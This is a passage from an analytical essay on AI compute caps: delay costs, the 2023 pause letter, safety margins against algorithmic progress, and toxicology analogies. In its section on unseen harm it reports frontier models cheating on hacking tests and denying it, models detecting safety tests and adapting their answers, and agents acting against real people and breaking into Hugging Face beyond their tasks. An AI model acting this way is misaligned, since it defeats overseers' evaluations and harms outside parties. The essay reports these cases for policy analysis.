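That last result would alarm most people, and there are good reasons to distrust it. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which he acknowledges many people dispute. His second model also allows only a choice between AI now and AI never. A cap that governments can later raise mostly delays the benefits, which is a smaller loss than giving them up for good. Jones notes that waiting may be best if safety research can reduce the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses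 to his model, and in results from corrected code posted in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

Jones's later work, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), lends more support to caution. It reports that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the usual American valuation of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Under most of the assumptions he tried, Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified, even without counting future generations. A cap that removed one percentage point of extinction risk could therefore be worthwhile even if it reduced growth a good deal.

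### The argument that delay costs lives

Bostrom makes the most forceful case against a long delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence therefore increases average life expectancy if

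(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any chance below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33%.

Like Jones's, this comparison sets going ahead now against never going ahead, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. He finds that the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Discounting the distant future generally lengthens the wait, as does assuming that people value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth. Giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor shortens it.

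About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would end nearly all of these deaths at once, delaying it by a year would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.8% chance of killing all 8 billion people. MIRI says that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify its agreement, which might last for decades. By this rough count, removing a 10% risk would justify a delay of about 13 years, and a 30-year halt would have to cut the risk by about 23 percentage points. MIRI thinks the danger is large enough for that, so the dispute is partly about how large the risk is and whether a halt would reduce it.

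The count also overstates the harm of delay, because superintelligence would not end all deaths immediately. MIRI's agreement also leaves existing models in use and allows supervised exceptions for medical models, so AI could still help with research on disease, though perhaps more slowly.

The count also leaves out everyone not yet born. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is startled that Bostrom omits them, since Bostrom's earlier work stressed the value of future generations. Haggstrom also thinks that most people would flatly refuse to accept a sizeable chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replied, in the comments on the LessWrong forum version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he was exploring one moral view that might form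 part of a more complex one, and that he would not endorse it all things considered.

Bostrom and MIRI also disagree about when to stop. Bostrom would move quickly until AI can match people, then hold it back for some months or a few years, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. MIRI wants to stop before anyone trains a system that capable. A compute cap suits only MIRI's plan. Bostrom's plan would need rules about releasing and using models, and companies would have to follow those rules despite pressure to compete.

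One objection to a 10^24 FLOP cap is that developers have already trained dozens of models above it without a catastrophe. MIRI replies that better algorithms make the record of old models a poor guide to new ones trained with the same compute. If that record is still the best evidence available, a government might prefer to set its cap at the level of the largest models already trained.

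## The 2023 pause letter: capping at the largest run seen to be safe

The best-known call to stop at the existing frontier came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described AI work as "still charging ahead", though the debate had deepened public unease about AI.

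The letter gave no compute figure. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days later, explained that most researchers considered total training compute a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the institute was in effect asking for a temporary cap at about that level.

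Later that year, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) included a related approach among several options for regulators in *Frontier AI Regulation*. If a model has been shown to lack dangerous capabilities, any model expected to perform worse is presumably safe too, so regulators need only consider models likely to outperform it. They had safety standards and licences in mind rather than a ban.

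Applied to a compute cap, the idea is to set the cap at the largest run that has done no serious harm. The institute wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that they could manage the risks. It used GPT-4 as the reference point because it was the strongest system on the market, and never called it safe. But a government that adopts this rule is relying on the fact that past runs did no serious harm, so it needs to know how much that proves.

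### The next tenfold step

If danger begins at a sharp point, a harmless run at 10^26 FLOP clears further runs of that size but not larger ones. In the running example, it rules out every value of T up to 26, which had 16% of the probability. The chance that the next tenfold step crosses the danger level is then

P(26 < T ≤ 27) ÷ P(T > 26) = (0.309 − 0.159) ÷ 0.841 ≈ 18%.

If a run at 10^27 FLOP also turns out to be harmless, the chance for the following step is

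P(27 < T ≤ 28) ÷ P(T > 27) = (0.500 − 0.309) ÷ 0.691 ≈ 28%.

Each safe run raises the expected value of T but also makes the next step more dangerous. The average of the remaining values of T is 28.6 after the run at 10^26 and 29.0 after the run at 10^27. The expected danger level rises by only 0.4 orders of magnitude while the largest run grows by a whole one, so the gap between them shrinks. Similarly, an 80-year-old can expect to die at a greater age than a newborn can, but is more likely than a 40-year-old to die in the coming year.

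The result depends on the shape of the distribution. Someone with no idea where danger lies might instead suppose that every tenfold step in compute has the same unknown chance of crossing T. If all values of that chance are equally likely at the start, then after n harmless steps the chance that the next one crosses T is 1 ÷ (n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. The table counts steps from 10^22 FLOP, an arbitrary starting point.

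| Largest harmless run | Risk of the next tenfold step, running example | Risk of the next tenfold step, Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5% | 25% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 20% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 18% | 17% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 28% | 14% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 38% | 13% |

The two methods nearly agree at 10^26 FLOP and then diverge. Laplace's rule treats all steps as alike, which is hard to justify when forecasters have a particular danger in mind, such as AI that can take over AI research, and can see models getting closer to it. The rising risks in the running example therefore seem more realistic. On either method, though, a government that raised the cap tenfold after a harmless run at 10^26, 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP would be taking a risk of more than 10% each time. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, complained that AI companies were already working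 this way, experimenting until their models became manifestly dangerous and only then considering a pause. He compared this to braking when a car's front wheels are already over the edge of a cliff.

### How many harmless runs are enough

If risk is gradual, even another run of the same size may end in disaster. Suppose each run at a given size carries the same chance p of serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that n runs in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often treat a value of p as ruled out if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives this test satisfies

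(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Under the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n after n harmless trials. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projected from past trends that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If there are 30 and none does serious harm, the risk per run could still be as high as 10%. At that rate, at least one of the next 30 runs would almost certainly do serious harm. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take 300 harmless runs, or about $30 billion at $100 million each.

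Real runs aren't independent, either. Models from one company share data, code and training methods, and companies train new models on the outputs of old ones. A weakness common to all 30 models might cause harm in all of them, or in none for years, so 30 runs may provide little more evidence than a few.

The largest run has the least evidence of safety, because there may be dozens of models near 10^25 FLOP but only one or two at the very top. The approximation 3/n is inaccurate for such small numbers. By the exact formula, a single harmless run rules out only risks above 95%. If risk rises gradually, a government would do better to set the cap somewhat lower, at a level where developers have already trained many models.

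### Harm that nobody has seen

Both calculations assume that somebody would have noticed if a model were dangerous. One reason to doubt this is that models can gain abilities after training ends. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it produce many answers and pick the best. For each technique they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

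Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. Its compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. Most techniques in the survey had gains above 5. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also warned that many gains were confined to one kind of task, whereas more training helps with nearly everything.

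Even so, gains of this size can make a model dangerous after it has been seen to be safe. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is harmless when it first appears, and later techniques make it as capable as if its developer had used five times as much compute. In the running example, this has a 12% chance of taking the model past the danger level. A twentyfold gain has a 24% chance, which is more than the risk from a training run ten times larger. Reasoning step by step also tends to help larger models more, so the model whose training run sets the cap may be the one that later improves most.

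The survey is three years old, and developers now build many of these techniques into their models before releasing them. But changing what surrounds a model can still improve its performance. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich, describes a test of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 on 100 programming problems. Changing its tools, the information it received and the feedback on its work raised its score from 52.5% to 65.5%, with no further training. Its score on security tasks also varied widely with the set-up.

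Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can take the model back if someone later discovers a new ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test, GLM 5.3, a later model that is free to download, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anderljung and colleagues worried that one developer might publish a model just below a compute limit and another might then train it past the limit. They suggested some restrictions on publishing models within one or two orders of magnitude of the limit.

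Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave hacking tasks to five frontier models to see whether they would cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked. A score earned by cheating is weak evidence of what a model can do. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as they would in ordinary use, which alone could let a dangerous model pass.

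More realistic tests would help, but they carry risks. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. The institute suspended its riskiest hacking tests and tightened its control of internet access before resuming most of its work in October. Such controls protect the public but may make a test less like a real attack.

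Some harm would take a long time to appear. A group that used a model to design a biological weapon might need years to build it, and would keep quiet in the meantime. The victims of a skilled hacker may not know that anyone has broken in. The 2023 letter also warned of propaganda and lost jobs, which would build up slowly, and nobody could trace them to a single training run. A few months after a model's release, there is still little evidence about whether it contributes to any of these harms.

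Davidson and colleagues proposed allowing for later gains with a safety buffer, so that developers would take precautions before a model reached the level of ability known to be hazardous. With a twentyfold buffer on compute, a harmless run of 10^26 FLOP would lead to a cap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, doubt that tests can establish safety at all, because testers can't look for kinds of failure they haven't thought of. They would use broad ability tests only to lower a compute limit when developers learned to get the same performance from less compute, and they too want a substantial margin for error.

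### The last safe run in 2026

In March 2023, the strongest model on the market was also probably one of the largest, so "no bigger than GPT-4" and "no more powerful than GPT-4" meant much the same thing, but they no longer do. Grok 4, the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, has been on sale since July 2025 and has caused no known catastrophe, so the rule, read literally, would set the cap at that size. But Transformer reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, perhaps because xAI lacked other companies' improved algorithms. Grok 4's record is therefore little evidence of what a company with better methods could build with the same compute.

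Whether a training run counts as safe depends on what "safe" means, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. Because this model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026, so that they could secure their software. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The Mythos run counts as safe so far if "safe" means that no disaster has followed, but not if it means that the developer could have sold the model to anyone without safeguards.

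Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute it used to train Mythos. The one public guess for Fable 5.0, about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, is below the estimate for Grok 4. If Mythos was of similar size, a cap at Grok 4's level would allow any company to train a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, while a cap low enough to rule out Mythos would also forbid another Grok 4, which has done no known harm. This could not happen if training methods were fixed and danger began at a single amount of compute, because every safe run would then be smaller than every dangerous one. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a new model might use less compute and data than one known to be safe and still be riskier because of a better algorithm, and that a regulator would need sensitive and hard-to-interpret information to tell.

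Companies also have stronger models that they have not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that recent progress looks much faster once these are included. Only a company's own staff and perhaps a few inspectors have used such a model, so it has had much less opportunity to cause visible harm than one with millions of users. The absence of a publicly known accident is therefore not enough to count it as a safe run. An unreleased model can still cause harm, as when agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test at OpenAI.

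A cautious government could reasonably reject Mythos and every model since, and choose one with years of public use, which would put the cap near GPT-4's training compute. A less cautious government would choose Grok 4. Both would be following the same rule, but their caps would differ by a factor of about 24.

### What the rule has in its favour

Capping at the largest safe run still has advantages over choosing a number from a forecast. It starts from something that has happened, so negotiators who disagree completely about where T lies can agree that a particular model exists and has not caused a catastrophe. Anderljung and colleagues also liked that such a limit can change quickly as regulators learn about newer models.

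This cap also takes away nothing people already have. The Future of Life Institute stressed that its pause would not affect systems already on the market, whereas the treaty Miotti proposed would have outlawed GPT-4. When the cap is set, the benefits of larger models are only hoped for, and Aguirre doubts that achieving them requires larger models. He would rather companies build controllable systems for particular problems.

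But unproven benefits can turn out to be real. If governments had permanently imposed the pause proposed in 2023, the world would probably not have had the solutions to open mathematics problems that OpenAI published in October 2026. Nobody could have proved in 2023 that larger models would find them. The same freeze might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. MIT Horizon (2026) reports that the open letter by AI company employees calling for a deliberate pace came one week after the break-in became public, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

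If companies expected a treaty to set the cap at the largest harmless run, each would want to finish a bigger one before the treaty took effect, to raise the cap. Negotiators could prevent this by counting only models released before the talks began. They would still have to decide how long to keep the cap at that level, because a run of the same size can produce a more capable model every year.

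## Measured algorithmic progress: how long a safety margin lasts

How quickly a fixed cap goes out of date depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers estimate at less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year. A cap set at a hundredth of the danger level would stay below it for almost ten years at the slowest estimated rate, but for little more than a year at the fastest.

### The threefold estimate

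The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law that treats the passage of time as if it enlarged both the model and its data:

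loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β.

Effective parameters and effective data grow by a fixed percentage each year, even if the actual amounts stay the same. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). The version that Ho and colleagues published at a conference later that year has a much wider 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 64 to 1.5 a year.

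The estimate covers only pretraining, and it can't separate better algorithms from better data. It also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, has called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, which is larger than any Ho and colleagues observed in their data. They warned that they had no compelling evidence that modern methods could make a tiny model perform like a huge one.

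### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers measured capability with test scores instead of loss, which lets them count some of the gains from post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and used it to estimate algorithmic progress. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

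where b rises as methods improve. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. This gave k = 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. But k rests on only 12 models. The four from the Llama 2 family alone give fourfold a year, and the four from Llama 3.1 give twentyfold.

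Aaron Scher of MIRI used a simpler method in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). For each of several test scores, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line to them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in an average weighted by his own judgement. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute and did better on tests.

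The lines range, though, from twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. A commenter objected that newer models are more closely tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more for each answer. Scher's overall guess was twentyfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter accepted that threefold was too low for what Scher was measuring, and offered a forecast that implied almost 13-fold for the following year.

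Scher measured catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability after someone first reaches it. Catch-up is faster than frontier progress because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. The faster rate applies if a company already has a dangerous model that others could copy. If nobody has one, developers can't distil the dangerous ability from an existing model, so the slower frontier rate is a better guide to how fast T falls.

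In February 2026, Ho reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that efficiency improved about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute but scored far higher on a test of general knowledge, gives a lower figure of two- to fivefold a year. Ho also doubted that the algorithms alone had improved tenfold a year. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of nearly a million, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few methods that work better at larger scales.

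### Improvements that need large runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most of the modern components had reduced the compute needed by less than half. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a weak transformer and 29 times as much to match a stronger one.

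Extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, the total gain from algorithmic progress since 2012 was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Both help more as runs grow, and at 10^16 FLOP the total gain might have been only twentyfold.

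The study extrapolates a long way, since the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and it does not cover reasoning models. If the extrapolation holds, though, part of the measured algorithmic progress came from larger training runs, which made existing methods more effective. A cap would stop training runs from growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

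Small-scale experiments suggest how slow algorithmic progress might become. Patel and Han, whose largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, found that efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Better data contributed a factor of 12 over the period, and better model designs contributed a factor of 3.7. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the rate at about 1.6-fold a year with model size and data held fixed.

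A treaty shouldn't count on a rate that low. Nobody is proposing a cap of 10^19 FLOP, and at 10^24 or above developers already benefit from most of the methods that need scale. Davidson thinks the growth of companies' training runs inflates their measured progress only a little, because they measure it every few months. In his hypothetical example, holding training compute at the previous year's level reduces the measured gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they had large runs to work with. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit they might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

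### From a margin to years

If efficiency improves g-fold a year, the danger level falls by log10(g) orders of magnitude each year. A safety margin of m orders of magnitude therefore lasts

m ÷ log10(g) years.

At threefold a year, log10(g) is 0.48, so one order of magnitude lasts 2.1 years. At tenfold, it lasts exactly one year.

Suppose negotiators choose a cap two orders of magnitude below their best estimate of the danger level, and the treaty takes 18 months to come into force. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the delay uses up 0.7 orders of magnitude of the margin, and the remaining 1.3 last another 2.7 years. If it improves tenfold a year, the delay uses up 1.5 orders, and the remaining 0.5 lasts six months. The table extends the example to the other estimates.

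| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | One order of magnitude lasts | Two-order margin left when the treaty takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 4.9 years | 8.3 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 3.1 years | 4.7 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
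| 10-fold | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 1 year | 6 months |
| 20-fold | Scher, overall guess for catch-up | 9 months | 2 weeks |

A cap can permit a dangerous run before its margin runs out, because the margin is measured from a best estimate of the danger level, and in the running example there is an even chance that the true level is lower. A cap two orders of magnitude below that estimate starts with a 16% chance of permitting a dangerous run. By the time the treaty takes effect, that chance is 26% at the threefold rate and 40% at the tenfold rate. A cap of 10^24 FLOP carries a 2.3% risk today, which would rise after two years to 6.4% at the threefold rate and 16% at the tenfold rate. Negotiators should choose a cap whose risk will still be acceptable on the last day before they expect to revise it.

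### Whether a cap slows the progress that erodes it

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress by restricting their experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI looked for evidence of this in 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP of all the experiments described in the original paper and noted how fast the hardware was.

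Many of the inventions took very little compute. The experiments that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 inventions used negligible compute, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, about 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would a rule limiting each developer to eight H100 chips.

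These hypothetical limits are far stricter than a treaty cap. Barnett applied them to the combined total of all the experiments behind an invention, while a treaty would limit each training run separately. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is also about a thousand times higher than GPT-2's total, so it would have excluded even fewer of the inventions.

The catalogue could understate how much compute research needs. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work that shows an idea still helps in a large model. The catalogue also omits post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, so some of the inventions that a compute limit appears to rule out might have appeared anyway. Barnett found that the compute behind the median invention was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If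 that continues, it will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and he thinks limiting experiments to that level might then slow progress.

Others think large experiments matter more than the catalogue suggests. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that helps mainly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a compute limit could prevent researchers from discovering it. Tadepalli's model, in which research compute counts for almost as much as labour, also implies that sharply cutting researchers' compute would slow them.

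These are good arguments for thinking that a cap would slow progress towards better models above the cap. They apply less to progress just below it, which is what erodes the margin. A company limited to 10^24 FLOP only has to test a method at that scale, as often as its budget allows, and doesn't need to know whether the method still works at 10^27. So the cap would remove the extra gains that come from making runs larger, but researchers could still look for methods that suit the largest run allowed.

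AI systems that do research could make that search much faster. If they multiply its speed by s, a margin lasts 1/s times as long. The 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project inferred for Anthropic would turn threefold progress a year into more than sixfold. The two-order-of-magnitude margin in the example would then have about one year left when the treaty took effect, instead of 2.7. A cap on new training runs would not end this speed-up, because people could keep using existing models.

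Better data may be especially easy for AI to find. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that an automated researcher could train small models on different data and see which did best. The speed-up has limits. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a report by Phil Trammell, who argues that even millions of automated researchers would have trouble dividing their work and recombining the results. Ho also expects a shortage of compute to slow progress a lot, but still gives about a 15% chance to roughly five orders of magnitude of progress in a year once AI has automated the research. At that pace, a safety margin of two orders of magnitude would last about five months.

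### Four ways to preserve the margin

The simplest remedy is to start with a larger margin. Regulators can divide a harmful dose of a chemical by a fixed safety factor because the chemical does not become more toxic every year, but a compute cap has to allow for all the algorithmic progress expected during its life. To last ten years, it needs a margin of 4.8 orders of magnitude if progress is threefold a year and 10 if it is tenfold. If the danger level is 10^28 FLOP today, the cap would be about 10^23.2 FLOP at the threefold rate. At the tenfold rate it would be 10^18 FLOP, which a single A100 chip can perform in an hour. A large margin works only if progress is slow or governments expect to replace the treaty within a few years. It also blocks the most safe training on the first day, when the cap is furthest below the danger level.

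A cap that falls on a schedule spreads that burden over time. If it falls at the same rate as the danger level, the margin stays constant, and developers can keep matching the best model the cap previously allowed but can't surpass it. However, negotiators must agree on the rate in advance. If the cap falls threefold a year while efficiency improves tenfold, the margin shrinks by about half an order of magnitude a year, and a margin of two orders lasts less than four years. If those rates are reversed, the margin grows by the same amount each year, and the cap restricts developers more than necessary.

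A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce each year, because inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to $1 million in under three and a half years, or in under two if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controlling compute would probably no longer be feasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Lowering the cap on a schedule can therefore keep a treaty effective for some years, but not indefinitely.

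Tying the cap to measured capability, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, avoids having to guess the rate. In the simplest version, regulators track the least compute that has reached a given test score, and lower the cap in proportion whenever a developer sets a new record:

new cap = old cap × (new record ÷ old record).

If a test score that once took 10^24 FLOP now takes 2 × 10^23, the cap falls fivefold. Inspectors need accurate compute totals and tests that developers cannot easily game. Such a rule could be erratic, since Scher's results imply that the cap would have fallen twofold or 30,000-fold in a year, depending on the score chosen. Averaging over many scores would help. Regulators would also have to decide how to treat distilled models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the compute used to train the original. Counting it as a record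 would cut the cap more than thirtyfold, even though distillation requires a stronger model to copy.

A more basic weakness is that an indexed cap moves only after somebody reveals an improvement. Developers would have a reason to hide their best methods, because disclosing them would lower the limit for everyone. Outsiders learned only in December 2026 how little compute most of Anthropic's recent models had taken. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, even a six-month delay in noticing progress leaves the cap about three times too high, so an indexed cap still needs a margin for unreported progress.

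The remaining option is to restrict research. If restrictions reduced progress from tenfold to threefold a year, each order of magnitude of safety margin would last about twice as long. Barnett thinks compute caps need such support, for instance from legal rules, to slow algorithmic progress. But his catalogue also shows that enforcement would be hard, since inspectors would be looking for experiments that fit on eight chips. Governments would need a workable definition of forbidden research and some access to what researchers and their AI agents were doing. Limits on research would also not replace the cap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of large runs as moderate evidence that restricting algorithms would fail if compute kept growing.

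The best starting point is probably a cap that falls every year by default, with capability tests to show when it should fall faster. The default matters because governments may not agree on revisions. Under MIRI's draft, for instance, either the United States or China could block a lasting reduction while better algorithms used up the safety margin. If the cap fell automatically, a government that wanted to stop this would have to persuade the others that algorithmic progress had slowed.

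## Chemical and radiation limits: safety factors and the no-threshold rule

Regulators of chemicals and radiation have set limits for decades without knowing exactly where harm begins. They assume that most chemicals in food have a safe dose, and they set the limit far below a dose that caused no visible harm in laboratory animals. For radiation that can cause cancer, they assume that no dose is entirely safe and choose a risk they are willing to tolerate. A treaty drafter could try to copy either method, but most of the evidence these methods rely on is missing for a compute cap.

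### A hundredth of the harmless dose

Toxicologists give groups of animals different daily doses of a substance, often for most of the animals' lives. They call the highest dose at which they see no harm the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. They divide it by ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others:

acceptable daily intake = NOAEL ÷ (10 × 10).

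If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 mg/kg, or 35 mg a day for an adult who weighs 70 kg.

Toxicologists divide by a larger factor when the data are worse, as with pulegone, a natural compound in mint oils. In the main long-term animal study, the lowest dose that caused harm was 37.5 mg/kg a day, and no harmless dose was identified. *Risk Assessment of Pulegone in Foods Based on Benchmark Dose–Response Modeling* explains that assessors in such cases divide by a further 3 to 10, for a total factor of 300 to 1,000. The resulting limit is 0.0375 to 0.125 mg/kg a day, or roughly 3 to 9 mg a day for the same adult. A European expert committee had earlier chosen a limit within that range, 0.1 mg/kg, based on a 28-day rat study, but the European Medicines Agency considered the study too short and too poorly documented to show a harmless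 dose.

Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the hundredfold factor for food additives in 1954. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) calls the choice arbitrary. In 1957 an international committee on food additives adopted the same factor "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee said the factor should cover, among other things, illness among consumers, errors in estimating how much people eat, and additives that make one another more harmful.

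Toxicologists later came to treat the factor of 100 as two factors of ten, one for differences between species and one for differences among people. Dourson and Stara (1983) observed that earlier authors had given somewhat different reasons for the factor, but that most of these came down to those two differences. Interactions between chemicals had been another reason, but in 1981 an international panel on pesticides decided not to allow for them, partly because it had so little data. The factor stayed at 100 even though it now had to cover less.

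### What supports the tens

The evidence for the tens came after they were adopted. In the early 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each ten into two factors, one for how the body absorbs and clears a substance and one for how strongly its tissues react. For differences among people in absorption and clearance, he had data on six drugs and an artificial sweetener. In five of the seven, the standard deviation was no more than 80% of the average. On a bell curve that wide, 99% of people are below 2.9 times the average, and Renwick rounded this up to 4 because the studies were small. That left a factor of 2.5 for tissue reactions, although his data would have supported a higher number.

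Renwick's figures for whole substances ranged from 1.2 to 7,500, so a factor of 100 would be far too strict for some and too lax for others. He conceded that his data could justify a tenfold factor for absorption and clearance alone in extrapolating from animals to people. Martin and colleagues report that he chose his sub-factors to multiply to 100, which spared regulators from re-evaluating every substance. They conclude that the two tenfold factors that make up the 100 are adequate for typical cases and were never meant to cover the worst case.

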